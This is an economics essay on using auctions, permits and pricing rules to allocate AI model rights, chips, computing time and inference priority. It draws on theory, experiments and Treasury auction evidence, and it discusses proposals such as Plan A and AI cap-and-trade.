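Suppose the share is 20 per cent a year. If the holder bids $10 million and the best challenger bids $8 million, the holder keeps the licence and pays the seller 20 per cent of the challenger's bid, or $1.6 million. If the challenger bids $12 million, it takes over the licence and pays the holder's bid of $10 million, of which $8 million goes to the holder and $2 million to the seller. The licence is permanent if the share is zero and a short rental if it is 100 per cent.

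The holder of a permanent licence tends to ask too much for it. Suppose that, apart from the value all bidders share, the licence is worth $5 million to the holder and could be worth anything from zero to $10 million to a single challenger. The holder's most profitable asking price is $7.5 million, which turns away a challenger who values the licence at $7 million. If the seller takes back half the licence at each auction, the holder's best bid falls to about $6.7 million, and that challenger gets the licence.

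But the holder has less reason to make improvements that a later holder would inherit, such as conserving the fish in a fishery. At 20 per cent a year, it has only about half the proper incentive to make an improvement that pays off after two years. Weyl and Zhang prove, under fairly general assumptions, that the best share is always above zero and below 100 per cent. In their numerical illustration, it is about 34 per cent, though they stress that the right figure would vary widely.

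A deployer with hosted access, unlike the owner of a fishing right, usually improves its own product and not the model. If the next holder inherits no improvements, the main argument for a lasting right disappears, and the theory supports short rentals. But Weyl and Zhang also find that the cost of setting up a new user lowers the best share, because fewer changes of holder are then worthwhile. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang note in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* that three years is too short to recoup some investments in wireless networks. A deployer that has rebuilt its product around one model could face a smaller version of the same problem within months.

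A shrinking right seems particularly useful for AI because the holder pays in instalments at prices set by later auctions. If a better model appears and the right loses value, the holder's payments fall too. This shifts some of the risk from the deployer to the seller, which should help small companies that could not afford to be wrong about a long-term right.

Developers would probably not adopt shrinking licences voluntarily. In Weyl and Zhang's main model, the seller always earns less from a shrinking licence than from a permanent one, although the loss is very small when the share is small. A government selling permits might accept that loss. Their model assumes that only one company can use the resource at a time and that its use does not harm anyone else. Neither assumption holds for a widely shared AI model with competing deployers. A company that wanted the right only to block a rival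 could keep winning it every year.

### An all-pay auction for approving models

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) apply auction theory directly to AI deployment in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, but for a different purpose. Developers submit their models to a regulator, which measures how well each complies with a standard, such as one for safety or fairness. A developer's "bid" is the money it has already spent making its model comply. This is an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, because a developer cannot recover that money if the regulator rejects its model.

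The regulator rejects every model below a minimum threshold and approves all the others. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the better one in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. With a plain threshold, a developer has no reason to spend more than the minimum. The bonus changes that. If p is the cost of reaching the threshold, v is what the bonus is worth to a particular developer, and F(v) is the share of developers to whom it is worth less, the developer's best bid is

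b = p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

The last two terms together are positive, so every participant spends more than p. For example, suppose the most any developer could gain from approval and the bonus together is $10 million, reaching the threshold costs $5 million, and the bonus is worth $2 million to one developer. If values are spread evenly, as Bornstein and colleagues assume in one version, this developer has about a 55 per cent chance of winning its pairing and spends about $5.55 million. The bonus also draws in developers that would otherwise stay out. A developer that valued approval alone at $4.8 million would not pay $5 million for it, but the chance of a bonus could make entry worthwhile.

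Bornstein and colleagues report gains of 20 per cent in compliance and 15 per cent in participation over a plain threshold. They calculated both figures from formulas and assumed distributions of developers' values, without a trial involving any regulator or company. The 20 per cent is more exactly a rise in spending on compliance, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market*. The gain depends on how demanding the threshold is. With evenly spread values, the formula gives about 19 per cent more spending when meeting the threshold costs a quarter of the highest possible value, but only about 10 per cent when it costs three quarters. Participation hardly changes when the threshold is very cheap or very expensive to meet.

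Their one experiment with trained models tested the assumption that better compliance costs more. They trained image classifiers to identify gender and raised the share of training pictures from under-represented racial groups from 5 to 50 per cent. On their measure, the gap in error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Collecting such pictures costs money, so the result supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, but it is weak evidence about whether spending more makes a large language model reliably safer.

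The regulator could still show favouritism, because it chooses the tests and scores the models. Random pairing adds some luck, since the second-best model gets nothing if it is paired with the best. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times, or sharing the bonus according to each model's rank. According to the university's account, somebody would first have to set up a regulator and develop accepted ways of measuring safety.

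The auction rations only the bonus. Every model that meets the threshold gets approval, so no developer has to outbid another to enter the market. The bidders are developers seeking permission to release their own models, not deployers competing for access to someone else's. A regulator could use a threshold like this to decide which models may go on sale, but the developer of an approved model could still refuse to sell to any customer.

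## Batches of chips and permits for computing power

A deployer that has won the right to run a model also needs chips to run it on, unless the developer supplies the computing power as part of the deal. An auction could allocate chips, rented time on someone else's chips, priority in the queue for a busy service, or permits to build or run chips. These differ in how easily buyers can resell or hoard them and in how hard the rules are to enforce.

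### Chips, rented time, priority and permits

| Item for sale | Resale | Hoarding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Easy, unless a contract or export law forbids it | Possible, but stored chips lose value when a new generation appears | Hard once the chips have left the seller |
| Rented time | Possible if the provider allows it | Nobody can store an hour, but a company can book capacity and leave it idle | Easy for the provider, which can cut a customer off |
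| Priority in a queue | Pointless, since it lasts seconds | Practically impossible | Hard for customers, who cannot see the queue |
| Permits | Easy if the rules allow trading | Easy if unused permits stay valid | Only possible if the state knows where the chips are |

Even if a chipmaker admits only qualified bidders to its auction, a winner could resell the chips to a company the chipmaker had turned away. Renting out computing time avoids this problem because the provider keeps the hardware, but customers are then as vulnerable to being cut off as deployers with hosted access to a model.

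Zang and Andrade (2025), in *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, compare rented computing time to electricity, since an unused hour is lost. Both work for Gensyn AI, and they want a market in which anyone with idle machines can rent them out. Software can now pause a job, check the work so far and resume it on a different machine, so they treat hours on machines of similar speed as interchangeable. Each speed tier has its own price.

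Zang and Andrade decided against an auction, which they consider too slow for this purpose and hard on small participants. Instead, a formula sets a posted price for each period. The price rises as the ratio of jobs to providers willing to work at a fixed minimum price goes above one. The system then matches jobs with the cheapest providers that can complete them. They prove that users get at least half the value they would get from perfect matching, even if jobs arrive in the worst possible order. A published formula leaves little room for favours, though someone still has to choose the formula and define the tiers. Under some conditions the formula also sets the price too low, and some jobs have to wait, as they would under any posted price.

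### Plan A's permits

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, released *AI 2040: Plan A*. The scenario describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the scenario, governments cap the production of robots and computing power and let it grow at most fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

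*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes a passage in which "permits to build robots or compute are sold to the highest bidder" within a cap. Companies can then trade the permits freely, and the government pays out most of the revenue as a Citizen's Dividend.

Officials could not choose which bidder gets a permit, but they would have plenty of discretion elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, explains that chip factories would ship only to licensed customers, for use in data centres open to inspectors from both countries. An official who could not refuse a company a permit might still refuse it a licence. Foreign inspectors would check where the chips went, but they would have no particular reason to ask why one American company got a licence and another did not.

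The cap also requires a conversion rate between different chips. If officials count computing power in H100s, they have to decide how many H100s a chip from Google or Huawei is worth. A company whose chips they rate too low would need fewer permits than its rivals for the same work.

Free trade in permits would let a rich company buy up smaller companies' permits. Limiting how many permits each bidder could win would achieve little if the winners could then sell them all to one buyer. As with model rights, a company might also buy permits just to block a competitor. This would be easier than hoarding chips, because permits take up no space and do not become obsolete. A rising cap would, however, reduce their value.

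Enforcement looks feasible for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of the chips already in use. Consumer chips are harder to control. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would not restrict them unless production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level. Governments might then have to cap them too, or require redesigns that prevent AI training.

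### Who would own the chips

Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $45,000 per American adult in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. Astral Codex Ten gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, with the payment tied to the amount of computing power. Even $45,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults comes to about $12 trillion a year, more than a third of what the American economy now produces. The plan reaches these figures only by assuming explosive growth. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both the growth and the idea of paying for so much welfare from permits alone. Krier's employer would presumably have to buy a lot of permits, but the doubt about revenue is still reasonable.

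If the money did arrive, it would be shared out as a dividend, but a narrow group would still own the chips and robots. Growiec and colleagues treat the plan as equivalent to a tax on chips and robots that pays for a universal basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because a company pays before it builds anything. In their model, ownership matters more as AI improves, because once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots.

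They find that universal basic capital, which gives everyone a capital stake they cannot sell, would reduce inequality in ownership as well as income. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that ownership matters because transfers to people who own nothing could continue indefinitely, but only as long as the owners kept cooperating to pay them.

Growiec and colleagues derive these results from assumptions about technology and do not model an auction. Still, their argument supports the worry that even a fair auction could leave a few rich companies with most of the computing power.

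Other critics question whether a cap on chips would improve safety. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries that the plan lets chips accumulate while it holds back the algorithms that run on them. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use all that "dry tinder" at once. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that limiting large data centres would not help if researchers found an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, though the plan does include measures to slow research on algorithms. Another commenter would instead let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of chips much more tightly.

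The writer Ramez Naam objects to the controls themselves, calling them "profoundly authoritarian" despite their good intentions. The blogger thezvi replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that comparing them to the worst governments in history is hyperbole and that the plan tries to minimize restrictions. They disagree mostly about how dangerous AI will become.

### Free allowances and lobbying

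*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes giving companies free permits, to save energy and give small companies a new source of income. The scheme would cover inference (running finished models) but not training. Each year a regulator would give every large user of computing power permits measured in units of electrical power. Companies could trade them or save them for later years, and any company that used more than it held would pay a heavy penalty.

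The number of allowances is A = O × B × C. O is the company's output, measured as the number of computations it performs, and B is a benchmark for how much power each computation should take. C is an "assistance factor" that the regulator sets for each company.

Suppose a company's output and the benchmark entitle it to 1,000 allowances when C is 1. If its efficient chips need only 900, it can sell the other 100. If the regulator raises C to 1.2, the company gets 1,200 allowances and can sell 300. At a market price of $200,000 each, the extra 200 allowances are worth $40 million, so the company would have good reason to lobby for the increase. Auctioning the allowances would remove this windfall, just as auctioning chips would remove the windfall from underpricing them.

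Bornstein and Bedi say C could be 1 for everyone, but they also suggest raising it to reward clean energy or to keep companies from moving abroad, and lowering it to punish dirty energy, past violations or monopolistic conduct. These adjustments require judgments about individual companies. Threats to move abroad would be especially hard to assess, since companies with no intention of leaving can make them too. Fixing C at 1 would remove the most obvious opening for favouritism, but companies would then lobby over the benchmark and the definition of output.

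Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would perform fewer computations under the scheme, which is a further problem with the formula. In their model, a company balances the benefit of more computing against a cost, a, per computation. Under the scheme, each computation also uses up allowances that the company could have sold for b. Its best number of computations therefore falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how quickly extra computing improves results. For example, if k and a are both 1 and b is 3, computing falls by half.

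But the proof treats the company's allocation as fixed, whereas in the proposal it rises with output. If a company is exactly as efficient as the benchmark and has a C of 1, an extra computation uses up allowances worth b and later entitles the company to new allowances worth the same amount. Apart from the delay, the two cancel out, so the company has almost no reason to compute less. A company more efficient than the benchmark would even gain allowances by expanding. Companies would still have an incentive to use less power per computation, but the total number of allowances would not be a firm cap. An auction of a fixed number of permits avoids both this problem and the dispute over C.

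### Why chips are not identical

Real chips are often not interchangeable, unlike the ten lots in the earlier example. A newer generation does more work with the same electricity. The same chip may come under different export rules depending on the country where it is installed. A company that wins chips at auction can use them only where it has power and cooling for them. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* described companies that had run short of computing power after underestimating demand or failing to secure energy, chips or data-centre leases.

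Chips can also be worth more together than apart. To train a large model, a developer spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so 3,000 chips linked in one building are far more useful for training than 1,000 in each of three cities. Smaller groups of chips are often enough for a deployer that answers separate requests from users. Economists call goods complements if they are worth more together and substitutes if they can replace one another, as two similar clusters in different places can.

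Any lot size the seller chooses therefore favours some bidders over others. Small deployers cannot afford to bid if only whole clusters are for sale, but if the seller splits the clusters, a developer that needs a whole one may pay a high price for only part of it.

Suppose a seller splits a cluster into three lots. A developer values all three together at $30 million, but values two at only $8 million and one at only $4 million. A deployer wants just one lot and values it at $12 million. Selling all three lots to the developer creates the most value, because splitting them between the two buyers would create at most $20 million.

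The seller takes a separate sealed bid for each lot, and winners pay what they bid. The developer bids $10 million on each lot. The deployer wins one with a bid of $11 million. The developer wins the other two, paying $20 million for lots that are worth $8 million to it, a loss of $12 million. Economists call this the exposure problem.

### Simultaneous ascending auctions

In a simultaneous ascending auction, the seller offers all the lots at once and bidders raise their offers over several rounds. No lot closes until bidding has stopped on all of them. The FCC has used this format for spectrum since 1994. It works well for substitutes, since bidders can switch to whichever lot is cheaper, and similar lots sell for similar prices. Bidders can also watch the total price of a set of lots and give up on the set if it gets too expensive.

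But they may find out too late. In the example, suppose the developer is the highest bidder on all three lots at $10 million each, and the deployer then bids $11 million on one. If the developer stops bidding, it loses $12 million, as before. If it bids $12 million to get the lot back, the deployer moves to another lot and bids $11 million there. The deployer stops only once the developer has bid $12 million on all three lots. The developer then pays $36 million for a cluster worth $30 million, a loss of $6 million.

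A developer that expected this might not bid at all. The deployer would then get one lot for almost nothing, and the other two might go unused. The seller could let bidders withdraw for a penalty, but a bidder could then make bids it did not intend to honour. The format also needs rules to stop companies from waiting until the last round to bid, and visible bids let rivals signal to one another.

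### Package bids and the product-mix auction

With package bidding, the developer can bid $30 million for all three lots together, without the risk of winning only some of them. The seller accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, so the developer wins the whole cluster. In a Vickrey auction, where winners pay the value of the bids they displaced, the developer would pay $12 million.

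The number of possible packages grows quickly with the number of lots. Ten different lots can form 1,023 packages, and thirty can form more than a billion. Zang and Andrade note that finding the best combination is too hard for markets that must respond in real time. A chipmaker that held a sale every few months would have time to find it. It could also simplify bidding by making all the lots in one cluster identical, so that bidders only had to say how many they wanted.

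Package bids can put small companies at a disadvantage. Suppose a developer would pay $30 million for a package of three lots, while three deployers each want one lot and value it at $11 million. Together the deployers would pay up to $33 million, more than the developer. But in an auction with rising bids, each deployer might hold back and hope that the other two would raise their offers enough to beat the developer. If all three held back, the developer would win.

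Vickrey pricing removes the deployers' reason to bid less than their true values, but it creates other problems. Each deployer would pay only $8 million, which is the developer's $30 million offer minus the $22 million that the other two deployers together bid. The seller would collect $24 million after turning down $30 million, and the developer could fairly complain. Charging each deployer $10 million would match the developer's offer, but would give the deployers a reason to underbid again.

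A more serious weakness is that a company can bid under false names. Suppose a company values all three lots together at $24 million, so it should lose to the developer. It registers as three bidders and bids $30 million for one lot under each name. Any two of these bids would beat the developer without the third, so under the Vickrey rule no single bid displaces anyone, and the company pays nothing for the whole cluster. A seller using this rule would have to investigate who owns each bidder.

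Paul Klemperer, an economist at Oxford, designed the product-mix auction for the Bank of England after the 2007 run on the bank Northern Rock. The Bank wanted to lend to commercial banks against collateral of varying quality, without deciding in advance how much to lend against each kind. Bidders submit sealed bids in a single round, and each bid can list alternatives.

A chipmaker could use it to sell different generations together. Suppose it has one lot of new chips and one of older chips, and three companies each want one lot. These are the most they would pay, in millions of dollars:

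| Company | New chips | Older chips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

The auction finds the lowest prices at which demand matches supply, here $5 million for the new lot and $3 million for the older one. At these prices, Company A gains most from the new lot. B would gain $3 million from either, so it can take the older one, and C would gain nothing from buying. If the new lot were any cheaper, both A and B would want it, and if the older lot were any cheaper, both B and C would want that one.

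The seller can also publish a schedule that offers more new chips as the price gap widens. It must fix the schedule before seeing the bids, or it could adjust the mix to suit a favoured customer. Because there is a single sealed round, the auction is quick and companies cannot use their bids to signal to one another. But the standard version is designed for substitutes and does not let a company bid for three lots or nothing. It would therefore suit deployers choosing among chip generations or locations better than a developer assembling a training cluster. Bidders would also have to trust the seller's calculation, as in any sealed auction.

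### Auctioning places in the queue

When a hosted model is busy, the provider must decide whose requests to answer first. Most large providers sell two or three levels of priority at fixed prices. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, designed an auction in which users bid for faster service. In each bid, a user states how much it would be worth to move a request from the back of the current batch to the front, on the assumption that each step forward is worth the same amount.

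Many requests begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions. The auction groups these requests so that the system can process the shared text once and reuse the result. Sorting requests individually by bid would separate them and waste chip time. The auction instead ranks groups by their average bid and ranks any smaller groups inside them the same way.

Suppose a batch has four requests. Three share the same opening text and have bids of 9, 2 and 1 cents, an average of 4. The fourth is unrelated and has a bid of 5 cents. The unrelated request goes first because its bid is higher than the group's average, even though one user in the group bid 9. It pushes each of the other three back by one place, a third of the way from front to back. This costs their users a third of their combined 12 cents in bids, so the unrelated request's user pays 4 cents. This is a version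 of Vickrey pricing, and within a single batch it makes honest bidding the best strategy.

Harris and colleagues tested the design with SGLang, a widely used system for running models. Compared with an equally efficient order that ignored bids, the auction raised the total value to users by 12 to 18.6 per cent when bids were unrelated to the groups, and by up to 100 per cent when they were related. Average waiting times barely changed. The auction captured about 80 per cent of the value that sorting purely by bid would have produced, but sorting by bid made average delays up to twelve times as long. This measure of value counts only a request's place in the queue, so it leaves out that extra delay.

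A user with a fixed budget who bids honestly over many batches might spend it all too early. Harris and colleagues add a program that scales each user's bids up or down as the money runs out. They prove that the program's average shortfall per auction against the best plan made in hindsight shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows.

The design would replace a few broad price levels with a published rule for ordering requests, but it covers only one model on one machine and does not address how requests are chosen for each batch. A provider could slow down a competitor by leaving that company's requests out of the next batch, or by sending them to a busier machine, while still running every auction honestly. A deployer's place in the order also depends on which other companies send similar requests, so a high bidder may wait because it is grouped with low bidders.

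## Pricing rules for selling many identical units

When all the lots in a sale are identical, each company can state the most it will pay for a first lot, a second and so on, without having to bid on packages or list alternatives. The seller accepts the highest bids until the lots run out. What the winners pay depends on the pricing rule, which also affects how much companies bid.

### Four ways to set the price

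In a pay-as-bid auction, a winner pays what it bid for each lot.

In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same price per lot. In the examples below, that price is the highest bid the seller rejected. Some sellers, including the US Treasury, charge the lowest bid they accepted instead.

The Vickrey auction, named after the economist William Vickrey, works for identical lots much as it does for packages. To work out what a company owes, the seller sets that company's bids aside and ranks everyone else's. Let β(1) be the highest of these, β(2) the next highest, and so on. If there are m lots and the company wins x of them, it pays

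β(m − x + 1) + … + β(m).

These are the bids that would have won if the company had stayed away. As Brown University's *Clinching Auction* explains, the company pays exactly what the other bidders lose because it takes part. Its own bids affect how many lots it wins but not the price of any of them, so it has no reason to misstate what the lots are worth to it.

The economist Ausubel, in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, proposed an open auction that leads to the same payments:

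1. The auctioneer announces a low price, and each company says how many lots it wants.
2. For each company, the auctioneer adds up what its rivals want. If they want fewer lots than are on sale, the company is certain to win the difference. It has "clinched" those lots, and it pays the current price for any that it had not clinched before.
3. The auctioneer raises the price and asks again. Companies may lower their demand but not raise it. The sale ends when demand no longer exceeds supply.

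### Two lots and two companies

Suppose a chipmaker offers two identical lots. Company A values each at $10 million. Company B wants only one and values it at $8 million. Both companies know these figures. Total value is highest, at $20 million, if A gets both lots.

Under uniform pricing, if both bidders were honest, A would bid $10 million for each of two lots and B would bid $8 million for one. A would win both lots at the highest rejected bid, $8 million each, and make a profit of $4 million. If A instead bids for only one lot, the seller has two bids for two lots and rejects neither, so the price is zero and the seller earns nothing. A's profit rises to $10 million, but the total value falls by $2 million because B gets a lot that A values more.

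Under the Vickrey rule, A wins both lots. Without A, B would have won one lot with its bid of $8 million, and nobody would have wanted the other. A therefore pays $8 million in total and makes a profit of $12 million. If A asked for only one lot, it would save the $8 million but give up a lot worth $10 million.

Ausubel's auction reaches the same result in two steps. At a price of zero, B wants only one of the two lots, so A clinches the other for nothing. When the price reaches $8 million, B drops out and A clinches the second lot at that price.

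Under pay-as-bid pricing, each company's best bid depends on what the other bids. B wants only one lot, so A can win the other with a bid of zero and make a profit of $10 million. Winning both is better for A only if it pays less than $5 million each. If B bids $5 million, A gives up on the second lot, and B could have won with a lower bid. If B bids less, A wants to outbid it. No fixed pair of bids is stable, so each company has to randomize. In the stable pattern, A bids zero with probability 3/8 and otherwise bids somewhere up to $5 million, while B bids below y million dollars with probability y/(10 − y), for any y up to 5. B then wins one of the lots about two-thirds of the time.

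| Rule | A's lots | B's lots | A's profit | B's profit | Seller's revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price, if A bids honestly | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Uniform price, if A asks for one lot | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Pay-as-bid, on average | 1.3 | 0.7 | 10 | 3 | 5.7 | 18.7 |
| Vickrey or Ausubel | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

(Money is in millions of dollars.)

A reserve price above $6 million per lot could fix the uniform-price sale. A would then make less than $4 million from buying one lot but still make $4 million from buying two, so it would rather buy both. A third company willing to pay more than $6 million for a lot would have the same effect. Either way, the seller would collect the full $16 million. But a real seller does not know what the bidders would pay, and a reserve above $8 million would make A pay more or leave lots unsold.

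Real bidders do not know each other's values either, which makes the guessing harder. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) note that working out the best bids in auctions of several units is typically intractable, even when all bidders agree on the probabilities.

### Demand reduction

Economists call A's tactic demand reduction, which means bidding for fewer units, or less for later units, to lower the price of the units won. Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) show in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* that the incentive is widespread.

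They start with two bidders who each want two units. One of them values each unit at v and expects its rival to bid honestly for a first unit and zero for a second. Let F(b) be the probability that the rival's first bid is below b, and f(b) the corresponding density. If the bidder raises its own second bid, b, by a tiny amount ε, its expected profit changes by about

[(v − b)f(b) − (1 − F(b))]ε.

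The first term is the gain from sometimes winning a second unit, and the other is the cost of paying more for the first unit whenever the rival keeps the second. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the bracket equals (v − 100)/100, which is negative for any b. The bidder should therefore bid zero for its second unit, even if it values that unit at 99. Its rival reasons the same way, so each gets one unit for nothing, and the sale achieves only three quarters of its possible value.

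In this case, there is also an equilibrium (a set of bidding strategies from which no bidder can gain by departing alone) in which everyone bids honestly. Ausubel and colleagues prove that this is exceptional. They assume that each bidder values every unit equally up to some maximum quantity, and that winning more units may lower a bidder's estimate of their worth but never raises it, because it means others did not want them. Under uniform pricing, an efficient equilibrium then exists only if all bidders have the same maximum, the maximum divides the supply exactly, and bidders with the same private information would value the units equally.

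The condition about division is the least obvious. Suppose a chipmaker sells 12 lots and every company wants up to four. The three highest bidders take all 12 and the fourth sets the price, so no winner can lower its own price. If every company wants up to five, the two highest bidders take ten lots and the third gets the last two. The third bidder's losing bid for a third lot then sets the price of the two it wins, so it has a reason to lower that bid.

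Buyers of AI chips would almost never meet these conditions. A large cloud company can use many times more chips than a start-up, and most companies presumably value their first lot more than their tenth. When later units are worth less than earlier ones, honest bidding is not an equilibrium even with two bidders.

The theorem does not quantify the lost value, which may be small. Ausubel gives an example loosely based on the first American spectrum auction, with five identical licences and a limit of three per bidder. One bidder would pay $123 million for a first licence, $113 million for a second and $103 million for a third. If it holds out for three, the price rises to $85 million each and its profit is $84 million. If it settles for two, the sale ends at $75 million per licence and its profit is $86 million. The third licence then goes to someone who values it at $85 million instead of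 $103 million, a loss of $18 million, or about 3 per cent of the total value.

### Why no rule is always best

Milton Friedman argued in 1960 that the US Treasury would earn more from uniform pricing than from pay-as-bid. The idea came from auctions in which each bidder wants one item, where charging the winner the highest rejected bid lets bidders safely bid their true value. Vickrey warned in 1961 that this does not hold when bidders want several units, but many economists missed the warning.

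Pay-as-bid has one advantage over uniform pricing. Bidding less for later units doesn't lower the price a company pays for its earlier ones, so a company that values all units equally has no special reason to cut its demand. All companies bid below their values. If they are alike, the units still go to the companies that value them most, but otherwise a stronger company may bid too far below its values and lose to a weaker one.

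Ausubel and colleagues calculated average revenue for two bidders who each want two units and value both equally:

| Range of the two bidders' values | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price, honest bids | Uniform price, demand reduction | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 to 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 |
| 0 to 66.7 and 0 to 133.3 | 61.2 | 55.6 | 0 | 55.6 |
| 0 to 80 and 40 to 80 | 62.0 | 73.3 | 0 | 73.3 |

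Pay-as-bid earns the most in the middle case and less than uniform pricing with honest bids in the last one. The formats have no fixed ranking on efficiency either. Ausubel and colleagues do find that pay-as-bid earns the most revenue, followed by Vickrey and then uniform pricing, when bidders are identical and their values fall steadily with each extra unit. But that result depends on strong assumptions, and companies that buy chips are far from identical.

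Sellers have not settled on one pricing rule. In a survey of 48 countries that Ausubel and colleagues cite, 24 used pay-as-bid pricing to sell government debt, nine used uniform pricing, and nine used both, depending on the security. The US Treasury switched from pay-as-bid to uniform pricing in 1998, and Britain's electricity market made the opposite switch in 2000.

### Experiments with sports cards and students

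List and Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, tested the theory at a sports-card show in Orlando. They held 164 auctions, each with two bidders and two identical cards. Half used uniform pricing and half used the Vickrey rule, and each bidder took part in only one auction.

For cards with a book value of about $70, the average bid for the second card was $11 to $12 lower under uniform pricing than under the Vickrey rule, as the theory predicts. Across all the auctions, the two bidders won one card each 65.2 per cent of the time under uniform pricing and 41.5 per cent under the Vickrey rule. List and Lucking-Reiley could not observe what the cards were worth to each bidder, so these results are only indirect evidence that cards went to the wrong bidders.

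Bids for the first card were $11 to $13 higher under uniform pricing, which the researchers could not explain with any theory they knew of. These higher bids roughly offset the demand reduction, and revenue did not differ significantly between the pricing rules. For cards worth about $3, the bids did not differ significantly either. People seem to reduce demand when enough money is at stake to make it worth thinking about, and a company spending billions on chips would have strong reason to think about it.

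Demand reduction is a smaller problem when more bidders compete. In *Demand reduction in a multi-unit auctions with varying numbers of bidders*, Reiley, List and Engelbrecht-Wiggans (2004) auctioned dozens more baseball cards and found that it became much harder to detect as the number of bidders grew.

In *Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1999) set the bidders' values themselves. In each auction, a student competed for two units against three or five computers. The student valued both units equally, at up to $7.50 each, and each computer bid its true value for one unit. Under uniform pricing, the student's best strategy was to bid zero for the second unit, however many computers there were.

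By Kagel and Levin's calculations, full demand reduction would still do less harm with more rivals. It would cut average revenue from $7.49 to $6.01 with three computer rivals, but only from $9.27 to $8.57 with five. In these auctions, at least, the loss of value from misallocated goods would be much smaller than the seller's loss, at about 3 per cent with three computer rivals and 1.4 per cent with five.

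With sealed bids, most students reduced their demand somewhat. About 61 per cent of bids for the second unit were more than five cents below its value, but only about a fifth were at or near zero. Nearly a third of bids for the first unit were above its value, which can only lose money. In an open version with a rising price, students could see each computer bidder drop out, and they understood much better when to stop. They won both units in 1.7 per cent of these auctions, compared with 15.3 per cent of the sealed ones, so open bidding made demand reduction worse. *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multiunit License Auctions*, by Goeree, Offerman and Sloof, also found demand reduction quite common in experiments with rising prices.

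Ausubel's auction largely got rid of it. About 85 per cent of students earned within 5 per cent of the highest possible profit on average, compared with 46.5 per cent in the open uniform-price auction and 13.6 per cent in the sealed one. People seem to find honest bidding more natural than strategic bidding. But the sealed uniform-price auction earned the seller more than Ausubel's did, contrary to theory, largely because some students kept bidding too much. Without them, revenue was about the same. Chip buyers are unlikely to make that mistake for long, so a chipmaker should not count on the extra money.

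### Tests with government debt

In September 1992 the US Treasury began a trial of uniform pricing for its two-year and five-year notes, which are loans to the government. It kept selling three-year and ten-year notes by pay-as-bid, which allowed a comparison. *Uniform-Price Auctions* (Malvey and Archibald, 1998), written inside the Treasury, reported the results.

The five largest bidders' share fell from about 45 to 35 per cent for the two-year notes and from about 53 to 36 per cent for the five-year notes. Over the same period, the largest bidders' shares of the other notes stayed level or rose. Under pay-as-bid, large dealers had kept their bids close to the expected price because they would have to pay whatever they bid. Under uniform pricing, a company that badly wanted notes could bid well above the market and still pay the common price, so other buyers' bids were mixed among the dealers'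 at the top of the list.

The change mostly helped the dealers' large customers, whose share rose from about 17 to 25 per cent by 1995 and then slipped back. It did not bring in new groups of smaller bidders. The largest dealers regained some of their share as they learned to predict the range of bids.

The effect on revenue was less clear. Investors trade Treasury notes before they are issued, so the Treasury could compare its auction prices with a market price at the same moment. By 1995 the gap was smaller under uniform pricing, but not by a statistically significant amount. Goldreich, in *Underpricing in Discriminatory and Uniform-Price Treasury Auctions*, found that uniform pricing cut the gap by half. *Discriminatory versus Uniform Treasury Auctions* (1996) found mixed results on price but more trading before uniform-price auctions, which suggests that more information was reaching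 the market. The Treasury adopted uniform pricing for all its marketable securities in November 1998.

Turkey sold its debt by pay-as-bid, so Hortaçsu and McAdams had to estimate what uniform pricing would have raised. They used the actual bids to infer what the securities were worth to each bidder. According to Ausubel and colleagues, the study found that pay-as-bid had raised more, but the evidence did not rule out equal revenue on average. France seems to be different, since Armantier and Sbai (2009) report that uniform pricing would have raised more in 118 Treasury auctions there.

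Government debt is worth nearly the same to everyone, and dealers can resell it within minutes. Chips have a resale market too, but their value depends much more on a buyer's power supply, software and customers. A chip sale would probably have fewer serious bidders than a Treasury auction. I expect demand reduction to be a bigger problem in chip sales, and the fall in the top bidders' share to be a weaker guide to their results.

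### The drawbacks of Vickrey pricing

Few sellers use the Vickrey rule, even though it rewards honest bidding and gives the lots to the bidders who value them most, partly because companies can pay different prices for the same thing. In Ausubel's example with five licences, the bidder that wins three pays $65 million, $75 million and $85 million, an average of $75 million. The bidder that wins two pays $75 million and $85 million, an average of $80 million. The difference follows from the published rule, but a chipmaker would have trouble explaining to a customer why a larger competitor had paid less per chip.

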